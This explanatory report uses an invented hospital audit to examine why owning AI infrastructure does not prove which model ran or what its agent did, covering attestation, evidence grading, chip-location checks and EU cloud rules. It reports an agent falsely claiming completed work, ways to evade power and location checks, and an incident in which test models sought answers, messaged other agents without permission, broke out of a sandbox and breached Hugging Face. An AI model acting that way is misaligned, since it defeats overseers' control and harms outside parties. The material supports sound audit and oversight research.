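# Why controlling the infrastructure an AI model runs on does not prove what the model did

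## What an operator controls and what an outsider can check

Many organisations run AI on machines they own or rent, and some must later show someone else what the AI did. A hospital may have to report this to a regulator, a bank to its auditors, and a software firm to a customer. The operator is the party that runs the machines and the AI system, whether or not it owns them. The relying party is the outsider who has to decide whether to believe a claim about the system. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of AI services, describes private deployment as common in finance, healthcare and government. In private deployment, the model runs in an environment the customer controls or audits.

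Take an invented hospital of this kind. It downloaded an open-weight model, meaning one that its developer publishes for anyone to download, and a clinical safety committee approved one release of it. The model runs on servers in the hospital's basement. Through it an agent reads patient records and drafts discharge summaries. The committee set conditions: the agent may open only the records of patients on the ward that asks, a content filter screens every draft, and the servers have no internet connection. In April an outside auditor arrives with four questions about March:

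1. Where did the computation run?
2. Which model ran?
3. Which policies applied? (A policy is a rule that software applies to the system while it runs, such as a content filter, an access permission or a network restriction.)
4. Which data did the agent read?

The hospital can answer all four questions immediately because it owns the servers, holds the model and wrote the settings. But it would give the same answers if someone had swapped the model in the second week of March, and if nobody had noticed the swap, its staff would believe those answers.

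### The parts of the system and the tools for checking it

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is running the model on input text to produce an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines both terms similarly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that those who download an open-weight model can modify it without restriction. The hospital can therefore adapt its model, but anyone with administrator rights to the machine in the basement can also retrain it overnight on a folder of old letters, leaving a different model under the old file name.

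The same document describes an AI agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. A model becomes an agent through a harness, the software around it that supplies instructions, memory and tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same weights in a different harness can open different records and follow different rules, so a correct answer to the auditor's second question does not answer the third or fourth.

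Attempts to answer such an auditor often use three cryptographic tools. The first is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST, the US standards agency, expects approved functions to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a string chosen beforehand, or two inputs that produce the same string. Applying a hash function to a model's weight files produces a weights digest, which changes if any byte of the files changes. If the hospital's digest equals the developer's, the two sets of files are the same, but this doesn't prove that the serving program loaded those files in March.

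To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly those bytes, but a false statement can pass this check too. To stop a server from reusing an old signed reply, the checker generates a random number, called a nonce, for each request and requires the signed reply to include it. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) replayed an old signed report against a new nonce on an emulated security chip, and the check failed as it should.

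A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the machine's administrator. It can also sign a report of the software loaded inside it, which is called remote attestation.

### Why the room, the lease and the power bill do not identify the model

Suppose the auditor starts with the second question, and two worlds are possible. In world A, the approved model answered every request in March. In world B, someone retrained the model in February without changing its name or size, and the altered copy answered every request in March. The auditor inspects the basement.

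| What the auditor finds | World A: approved model | World B: altered copy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers in the basement, running | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Lease and invoices in the hospital's name | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| March power bill | Ordinary | Ordinary | 1 |
| Approved weight files on a disk in the room | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Digest of the weights that the server loaded, taken by a method the auditor trusts | Matches | Does not match | Very large |

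The last column applies the law of likelihood, a rule from the theory of evidence set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. Evidence E supports hypothesis A over a rival B if and only if E is more probable given A than given B, and the ratio P(E | A) / P(E | B) measures how strongly. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds of A over B are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so evidence can change the odds only through it. When the ratio is 1, an auditor who thought world A nine times as likely as world B before the inspection should still think so afterwards. More documents of the same kind do not help, because each also has a ratio of 1. But if the approved model always passes the digest check and an altered copy would pass only one time in a hundred, a match has a ratio of 100 and raises the auditor's odds from 9 to 1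 to 900 to 1.

According to the encyclopedia, classical statisticians in the tradition of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson reject the law. The basement visit fails by their standards too, because its results are equally probable whether the model is the approved one or an altered one. Such a test flags an altered model no more often than it wrongly flags the approved one.

The ratio depends on which alternative the auditor has in mind, and "some other model ran" covers many. If the hospital had switched to a model a tenth of the size, its power bill would probably have dropped, so an ordinary bill is weak evidence against that. If it had sent its requests to an outside company, its idle servers would reveal that. The auditor therefore has to name the alternatives (a retrained copy, a more heavily compressed one, the right model with its filter switched off) and ask which of them each piece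 of evidence could expose. Engineers use the term model substitution for serving a different, smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one named or approved. The vendor OPAQUE (2026) said in an August announcement that holding the weights and the infrastructure does not prove that the approved model ran unaltered.

### Control, knowledge and proof

People who say they have an AI system "under control" often don't distinguish between being able to configure it, knowing what it did, and being able to convince someone else of what it did.

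The hospital's administrators have full control of the infrastructure. They choose the weight files, write the filter's rules and grant the agent its access rights. But showing what an agent did requires a record of the run, because a configuration shows only what the agent could do. Zhao (2026) argues this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with a hypothetical case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends, and an auditor tests a narrower version of that claim, covering only emails with attachments in March. The agent's settings include an approval step and let it write to any address, but they contain no record of the emails it sent, so nobody can tell from the settings alone whether the claim is true.

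The next records come from three separate systems: the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway. For one email, the agent's log lists a permission, the authorisation server's log shows that a person approved that permission for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway's log shows the delivery with a matching hash, so that email complied. For another, the agent's log shows only a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The gateway delivered that email, but the authorisation server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission for it, so this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

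How much an operator knows about its own system depends on the records it keeps and the checks it runs. In TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control*, Varun Sharma, who heads the company Neuvior, says an operator needs a traceable origin for the model, a hash or signature, the approved configuration, and a record of every material change, including changes to safety layers, prompt templates and retrieval sources. Sharma recommends integrity checks when a team builds the system, when it deploys it, and after any suspected incident. This is an opinion piece by someone in the trade, but the list is sensible, and a hospital that followed it would know a good deal about the system in its basement.

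An operator often needs no more than that. If the discharge summaries got worse on 12 March, the hospital's engineers want to know what changed that day and how to change it back, and they don't have to persuade anyone else. Neither does a team trying out a model on made-up records, or a firm choosing between two releases for internal use. Proof becomes necessary when someone who can't check for themselves, and has some reason for doubt, must act on the answer. That person may belong to the same organization. A hospital board that signs a statement about its AI relies on the IT department much as the auditor relies on the hospital.

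*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) sets a strict standard for verification. Under that standard, an AI artifact is verifiable if any party about to admit it can independently establish that it is what its producer claims, and so can detect tampering without trusting the producer or the infrastructure that stored and carried it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how regulators might oversee running models, separates monitoring, by which a regulator learns what happened, from verification, by which the regulator confirms that the monitoring report is true. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), written partly with treaties between states in mind, calls the operator of a computing cluster the "Prover" and the auditor the "Verifier". The Prover has to show that no undeclared work ran on the cluster.

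Ordinary logs fall short of this standard, however carefully an operator keeps them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls server-side logs self-certifying, because the organisation that produces them also controls the system that could modify them. Signing the logs does not by itself solve this problem. Sokolov observes that if someone had silently replaced the model or disabled a safety filter, the agent's signed record could be well formed and still describe something that did not happen, because the software whose integrity is in doubt produces every field in it. Sokolov compares such a record to an aircraft crew's logbook, which readers can rely on only if they trust the crew, and contrasts it with a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

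*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a definition of what a better record of an agent's actions must establish. For every action of a kind chosen in advance, such as a tool call or a file write, the record binds together which agent acted, what inputs and outputs it observed, and where the action came in the sequence. If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later denies or changes any of these, a checker will detect it and find the altered entry.

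Under Zhao's definition, an auditor can test a claim about an agent only once someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our AI runs under our control" is too vague to test. A hospital could start with "Every request from the wards between 1 and 31 March went to the model with this weights digest", but it would also need to name the record that would settle the claim and who writes it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, with the duties starting in December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for another, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records settle a given claim.

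### What could make the record false

A record can be wrong without anyone intending it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports measurements from a company that checked its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because the readings might have been partial, and 74 of those had returned exactly the number of bytes at which the measuring tool stopped reading. If a reading was cut off, its hash is correct only for the part that was read. The same problem would arise in the basement if a script timed out after the first few weight files and reported a digest for those alone.

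A supplier might also have a reason to change the model. A contractor that maintains the hospital's serving software for a fixed fee, for example, could save money by running a more heavily compressed model, which would need fewer processors. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from mid-2024 in which 11 of 31 commercial service endpoints gave answers distributed differently from those of the developer's reference weights. The audit does not establish whether the cause was cost-cutting, carelessness or legitimate engineering choices, and a relying party may not care. Owning the building offers limited protection. "Location is not the same as control", Sharma writes in TechRadar, and a supplier that keeps remote administration access can change the system from outside the building.

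The operator itself may be dishonest. For example, the hospital might use a faster model through the winter after the committee rejected it, and someone might then alter the logs before the audit. The operator has wider powers than any other suspect because it holds the machines, the logs and usually the signing keys. Keeping several logs adds little evidence if one administrator could easily rewrite them all.

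An insider or an intruder with administrator rights can do nearly all of this without the operator's knowledge. An intruder's code may even come with the model. According to Zhou and colleagues, a scan of Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, found 91 malicious models that execute code as they load.

Finally, the agent itself can give a false account of what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, which can be confirmed only by checking whether the reservation exists in the database. The hospital's agent could likewise end a summary by saying that it consulted only the ward's own records. That note is generated text, and if it is false, it harms the audit equally whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive. If the agent can also write to its own log files, the log is no more reliable as evidence than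 the note.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest of these parties whose tampering it would reveal:

| Grade and kind of evidence | The agent edits the record | The operator or provider alters it later | The provider invents it from the start | Someone breaks the hardware's root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the agent's own account | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
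| 1: ordinary logs that the provider keeps | Detected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| 2: signed records in a log that an outside witness follows | Detected | Detected | Undetected | Undetected |
| 3: records made inside attested hardware | Detected | Detected | Detected | Undetected |

A root of trust is the key or component that one has to trust because nothing beneath it can be checked. Every scheme has one, which is why the last column is included. In the hospital's case, the operator and the provider are the same party, so ordinary logs are weak evidence for the auditor. The scale measures resistance to tampering, not coverage. The timed-out digest script could run inside attested hardware and earn the top grade, but its digest would still cover only part of the model.

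### The owner's reply

The hospital's director could fairly argue that owning the servers still gives some real assurance. Hospital staff can log in to them, hash the files, read the settings and unplug a network cable. A customer who buys access to a model through a reseller can do none of that, and Zhou and colleagues say that without additional mechanisms such a customer cannot verify what the reseller serves.

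Controlling the infrastructure does provide some evidence of what a model did, especially to the operator, such as a hospital that runs the model in-house. Running it in-house rules out resellers and cloud companies as possible sources of a problem. Comparing the digest of the weights with the developer's catches a corrupted download or a wrong version, and repeating the comparison every week catches many later mistakes. If the only concern is honest error, the owner's own checks may be enough.

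Checking the hashes of the model files is weaker against someone with administrator rights. The check covers only the moment it runs, so it misses any later change to the files. The hashing program also runs on the system under suspicion, and an intruder who controls that system can give it the approved files while the serving program loads others.

For the auditor, the hospital's inspection is testimony, which can be weighed with the likelihood ratio. Suppose a hospital in world A always reports a clean inspection, while a hospital in world B, where the altered copy ran, does so half the time, either because its checks miss the alteration or because it conceals what they find. The ratio is then 2, which doubles the auditor's odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1. The report is stronger evidence than the lease but much weaker than the trusted digest, which gave odds of 900 to 1. An auditor who watches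 the administrator run the check gets stronger evidence than the report provides, at least for the hour of the visit.

Ghanem and Al-Bander reach a similar view in a different way. They grade auditors as well as evidence. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, an outside firm paid by the audited organisation gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party gets 3. They also grade how far the auditor's tools share components with the system under audit, and an audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. They calculate that an internal audit using a second agent from the same model family and ordinary provider logs would find and report 3.0% of what the first agent had missed, averaged over four kinds of fault. It would never catch an operator who rewrote the log. If the internal team instead had attested records, another vendor's model and fixed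 rule-based checks, the average would rise to 55.8%. These figures follow from assumed parameters, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and nobody has measured them in a real hospital or anywhere else. The direction is still believable, and it favours the director more than one might expect, because most of the improvement came without replacing the in-house team.

The auditor can still decide to take the hospital's word. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that can inform the choice. Many audits rest on trust in this sense, and a hospital with a good record and no motive to cheat may deserve it. The hospital will sometimes have to decide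 whether to trust another system. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a machine it does not know to be in a good state.

Control also lets an operator install safeguards that an outsider cannot. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for AI services and found that customers cannot, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider, because the party running the model has to install them. A hospital that runs its own model can buy processors with a TEE, or send its logs to an outside witness as it writes them, while an auditor can only ask the hospital to do so.

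## Evidence of place: ownership, data residency and chip location

Where the computation ran is the easiest of the auditor's four questions for the hospital to answer with documents. It has a lease, invoices and delivery notes for the servers, a maintenance contract and a log of who opened the basement door. These papers establish who is entitled to use the room and who is legally responsible for it. They are weaker evidence that the machines on the invoices are the machines in the room. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) studied how the United States could check that exported AI chips stay where their buyers promised to keep them. They rate paperwork as low in effectiveness, because companies can forge documents and hide information behind obscure corporate structures, and on-site inspection as high.

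Even inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The indictment alleges that real servers were sent to China and replaced with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The two researchers advise inspectors to check credentials, look for tampered stickers and test whether the equipment works.

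### What residency and jurisdiction settle

A data-residency commitment is a promise, usually in a contract, to store and process data only in a named country or region. The provider can support it with access logs, backup policies and diagrams of where data flows. The commitment matters because a country's courts and regulators can usually order searches, demand records or shut down services on its territory.

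The provider's home country may have similar powers over servers abroad. The US CLOUD Act compels US-based companies to hand over data that they host. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, indicated that this law makes it hard for those companies to meet the stricter European sovereignty requirements. A foreign supplier can also cut off service. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* cites the abrupt suspension of a leading US AI model in June 2026 as an example of the dependence that European policymakers had warned about.

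The hospital holds a copy of an open-weight model, so no foreign company can withdraw it. The patient records stay in the country, and a local regulator can enter the site with a warrant. These are good reasons to run the model in the hospital's basement, because they affect who can compel, inspect or switch off the system. But they would all still be true if an altered copy, rather than the approved model, had answered the wards' questions in March.

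### The EU's four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is the most detailed official attempt to grade cloud services by place and control. According to the proposal, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, which exposes European users to foreign data-access laws and to unilateral decisions that could disrupt service. The Act would set four "Union assurance levels" for cloud providers that serve EU institutions and public bodies, and Member States would assess which level each activity needs. It would not grade servers in a hospital's own basement, but it could apply if a public hospital moved its model to a rented cloud.

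The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contain the criteria. The main ones are these:

| Level | Data, machines and staff | Foreign control of the provider | Software and security | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines and customer data in the EU, unless the public body asks otherwise | Allowed, unless home-country law requires early reports of unexploited software flaws | State-of-the-art cybersecurity | The provider itself |
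| 2 | Staff and technical support also in the EU | Allowed, with safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Full list of software components; "substantial" security certificate | Independent auditor, with annual review |
| 3 | Staff must also be EU citizens | Barred, except for countries that the Commission approves | Much as level 2 | Independent auditor, with annual review |
| 4 | Sensitive customer data in the EU without exception | Barred | No foreign control over how software components develop; "high" security certificate | Independent auditor, with annual review |

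The certificates depend partly on a European scheme that does not exist yet, so national certificates would be used until it does. Most public bodies would need only level 1, the lowest. Mondaq reports that, under the Commission's working assumptions, about 70% of existing public-sector workloads would be at that level. The Commission estimates that 1% of public services need level 4.

No level requires evidence of which model ran. The closest requirement is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a service, which auditors would receive from level 2 upwards. Model names appear only under the rule that customer data must not train AI systems operated from outside the EU. There the Commission suggests that auditors look at model cards, which give a model's name, version and training sources. A provider could hand over the approved model's card while serving a different model.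 The same part of the annexes mentions tools that can show, record by record, what the provider used data for. These tools come close to answering the auditor's fourth question, but they are meant to detect forbidden training and would not show whether an agent opened the wrong patient's file.

The evidence for location also consists mostly of documents. The European Commission lists lease agreements, property deeds, purchase invoices, network diagrams and facility access logs, but no technical test of where a processor is. The list is only indicative, so a careful auditor could ask for a weights digest or a location test, but a provider would not fail any criterion for having neither. It could earn level 4 and still serve a more heavily compressed model than the one it names. The scheme would still achieve its purpose, which is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

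The Act is not yet law. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress. A week earlier, the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act presented a draft report. They warned that the Commission's text risks "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", and they want common EU standards and accredited auditors, according to the law firm Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Their draft is not the Parliament's final position, and the target for adoption is late 2027.

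The European Commission has already chosen cloud suppliers for EU institutions using an older Cloud Sovereignty Framework, first presented in an October 2025 call for tenders. According to heise's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, the framework scores providers on eight objectives, including control over data locations, protection from foreign law enforcement and supply-chain transparency.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

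Signal delay gives evidence of place that does not depend on paperwork. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known address, sends a chip a nonce, and the chip's signed reply arrives 5 milliseconds later. The signal made the trip twice, so one direction took at most 2.5 milliseconds, and the chip is at most 2.5 × 200 = 500 km away. For a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

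*d* = 200 × *t* / 2.

Indirect cables, busy routers and the chip's own computing time all slow the reply, which makes the circle around the landmark larger than necessary. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from a chip that is near or far. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside all their circles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to a rented cloud processor. The measured times were consistent with the true site and two of the 11 decoy data-centre locations around the world, and ruled out the other nine.

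One of the 169 landmarks that responded in that test was registered at the wrong location. It reported a round trip of under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from the registered location. The researchers' method finds the position that agrees with the most measurements, so it discarded this landmark's measurement. A landmark controlled by an adversary is a worse problem, because the adversary can report false times.

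The chip may also be outside the circle, because the landmark recognises it by a secret identity key. Anyone who extracts the key can install it in another machine near the landmark and have that machine answer instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key than existing chips have.

Some verifiers want an estimated position instead of a circle, so they must convert delay into distance, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies as a technical difficulty. The conversion also gives an evader more ways to mislead them. Avellar and Grunewald note that an evader could send traffic on a detour to make a chip seem farther away, or use private fibre and fast connections to make it seem nearer. Private fibre cannot exceed the limit of 200 km per millisecond, but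 it can be faster than the internet speeds on which a verifier might have based its estimates. Radio links come close to 300 km per millisecond, and at that speed the 5-millisecond circle has a radius of 750 km.

This method is too imprecise for the hospital. An extra tenth of a millisecond of processing adds 10 km to the circle's radius, so an ordinary landmark could place a chip in a region but not in a particular basement. The committee also barred the servers from connecting to the internet, so an outside landmark could not reach them. The auditor could bring a landmark into the building for a much more precise result, or inspect the servers in person. Either way, the auditor would learn only where a chip is at that time. That chip could answer every test from the basement while another machine elsewhere handled the wards' requests.

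### Location checks in chips and in US law

The people developing these checks mainly want to stop smuggling, and a rough location is often enough for that. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A landmark that gets a fast, correctly signed reply can confirm that the chip is still in the area.

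Developers have built a rudimentary version of the delay-based location check for NVIDIA's H100 chip. Avellar and Grunewald report that NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing location software that measures delays to servers the company runs, and that the software will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method cannot track a chip during shipping or storage, because the chip has to be running and connected to reply. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random recalls as an alternative to on-site inspection. The US government would name a chip by serial number and give its owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

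The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would have the Secretary of Commerce require location verification on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The bill does not specify the method. An early version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted on-site audits and certifications by US-headquartered companies as well as signal-delay checks. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

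On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the measure in the final defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the package. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measure, said exported chips should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that mandatory location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Neither side expects a location check to identify the software on a chip.

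### What power and traffic reveal about the work

A compute provider, meaning a company that rents out machines, knows where they are and can also measure how much power they draw, how much data passes between them and how busy their processors are. Training and inference use machines differently enough for a provider to tell them apart, but these measurements don't show exactly what a customer is running. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) observes that cloud operators have limited visibility into the algorithms on their systems.

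When many processors train one model together, they all compute at high power, exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Their power use therefore rises and falls regularly, and the traffic between them comes in matching bursts. Power use during inference depends on when users send requests and how long the answers are, so *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes the variation as random. A training run, by contrast, may keep thousands of processors near full power for days or months.

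Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). They tested it on simulated readings from a meter outside the operator's control. When the meter took at least two readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute recording. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a site doing only inference would trigger about three false alarms a day. For day-long monitoring, they combined the recordings and reduced false alarms to 0.1% per run.

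They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. This could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, though a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a model of a data centre, and readings from real buildings may be messier. The detector also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, even if it is not training.

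Closer access gives higher accuracy in ordinary conditions. Kimpson and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026. In one, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a very fast current probe around a processor's power cables and distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In the other, Rahman and Tajdari read the chip's own counters once a second, including power, memory and how busy the chip was. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% when someone deliberately disguised the hardest workloads.

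All these results concern broad types of work. Telling two versions of one model apart is much harder. A retrained copy of the hospital's model has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so the processor reads about as much memory and does about as many multiplications for each piece of text as it did with the original. Power, traffic and chip use should therefore be nearly the same, and a busy night on the ward would change them far more than the retraining did. A much smaller or more compressed model might stand out if the provider could compare its readings with those from the approved model under a similar load.

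Power readings could still help the auditor detect retraining, such as the February retraining in world B from the previous section. The monthly electricity bill gives only a total, but a meter outside the hospital's control that took frequent readings might have recorded the retraining. That would give the auditor a reason to look more closely. A record with no sign of retraining would be less useful, because someone could have retrained the model elsewhere and brought in the new files on a disk, and a small job on one machine may lack the regular pattern of power use seen in a large training run.

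### Attestation without an address, and Proof of Cloud

A signed remote attestation report, by contrast, can be good evidence of what software started inside a TEE, but a standard report does not identify the building the machine is in. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that reports from Intel's and AMD's systems certify that the processor is genuine and what state the software is in, and would look the same from a guarded data centre or an operator's garage. The location matters because someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract the keys that sign such reports.

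Their solution concerns confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical machine with others, and a confidential one runs inside a TEE. The method adds a second signed report, from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements of the software a machine loads. (A measurement is a hash taken at loading.) In outline, it works as follows:

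1. As the machine starts, the TPM records measurements of its startup software.
2. The TPM signs them with a key that traces back to a certificate from the cloud provider. That certificate vouches for the machine as part of the provider's platform.
3. The confidential virtual machine obtains its own report, which traces back to Intel.
4. The relying party checks both signatures and compares the measurements that the two reports have in common. If they do not match, it rejects the pair.

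Without the last step, a dishonest operator could combine a TPM report from a real cloud machine with an Intel report from a computer at home. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match proxy attack. The comparison has to cover several measurements because many machines share the same basic firmware, so a match on that measurement alone would only weakly link the reports. The stricter version, for customers who rent a whole physical machine, also measures the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. It locks the TPM's signing key to that measured state, so the key should not work if someone has started a different hypervisor.

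The researchers built this version on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors. In their evaluation, it countered the six kinds of software attack they considered, including forged measurements and tampering with the channel between components. They describe the performance overhead as minimal. They also proved, within a formal model of the protocol, that it behaves like an ideal location-aware TEE, even if the software on the host machine is malicious. The design does not transfer directly to AMD's system, which lacks comparable measurements of software loaded after startup.

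The proof depends on the cloud provider protecting its machines physically and issuing honest certificates. Rezabek and colleagues defend this assumption on economic grounds, since a provider caught attacking its own customers' machines would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This is reasonable for a large cloud company with thousands of customers and no interest in one hospital's audit. The same reasoning doesn't apply to machines in the hospital's basement, because the hospital would be certifying its own room. An auditor could therefore get stronger technical evidence of location from a hospital that rented its machines than from one that owned them, although the street address would still come from the cloud provider's records.

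## Incidents in which operators learned late what their own systems had done

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, control their systems more fully than the hospital controls its basement. They train the models, set up the servers and write the monitoring software. Yet both have published accounts of failures they discovered only afterwards, sometimes weeks later. Four of these cases are relevant to the auditor's questions.

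### Worse answers from Claude

In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software that serves the models. One began on 5 August, when routing software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. During this period, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

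The other two faults came from updates in the last week of August. A wrong setting caused some servers to insert stray characters, such as Thai script in the answer to an English question. New code also exposed an old error in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a chip. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the more likely ones. The compiler error sometimes removed the most likely word from the choice, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

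Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading the conversations that contained bad answers. Users' complaints exposed the faults, but the early ones looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Anthropic began rolling out a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. On 12 September it announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had found the root causes of the reported problems.

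A weights digest alone is not enough to answer the auditor's second question. The wrong setting and the compiler error were outside the weight files, so the digest could have matched while the answers got worse. A check on the model also has to cover the software that serves it.

Users could see that the answers were worse, but they could not tell whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate switch to a cheaper version of the model. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The detail in its account makes this believable, but readers have only the company's word for it.

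Anthropic also had millions of users who might complain. Suppose the hospital's agent drafts ten discharge summaries a day on each of ten wards. A fault in 0.8% of requests would spoil one summary on each ward about every 12 days, and a doctor who corrected it might never tell the IT department.

### The security test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in a sandbox meant to isolate the models from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI controlled the models, the sandbox, the internal server that supplied the sandbox with software, and the tools that monitored the network. By OpenAI's account, the models went looking for the answers to the test.

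In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents without permission, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** Another alert followed an outage of the software server. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. The tests resumed two days later.
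- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network started a new investigation.
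- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be the intruder.

OpenAI did not suspect its own models until nine days after the first compromise of Hugging Face's systems, although the first warning signs were by then almost two months old. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or see why the messages mattered, even though another team had noticed such activity in May.

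Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own records when a system that uses language models to sort security signals flagged it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events, which let it work out a timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched, but not identify the model responsible. It wrote that the intruder might have used a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model with none.

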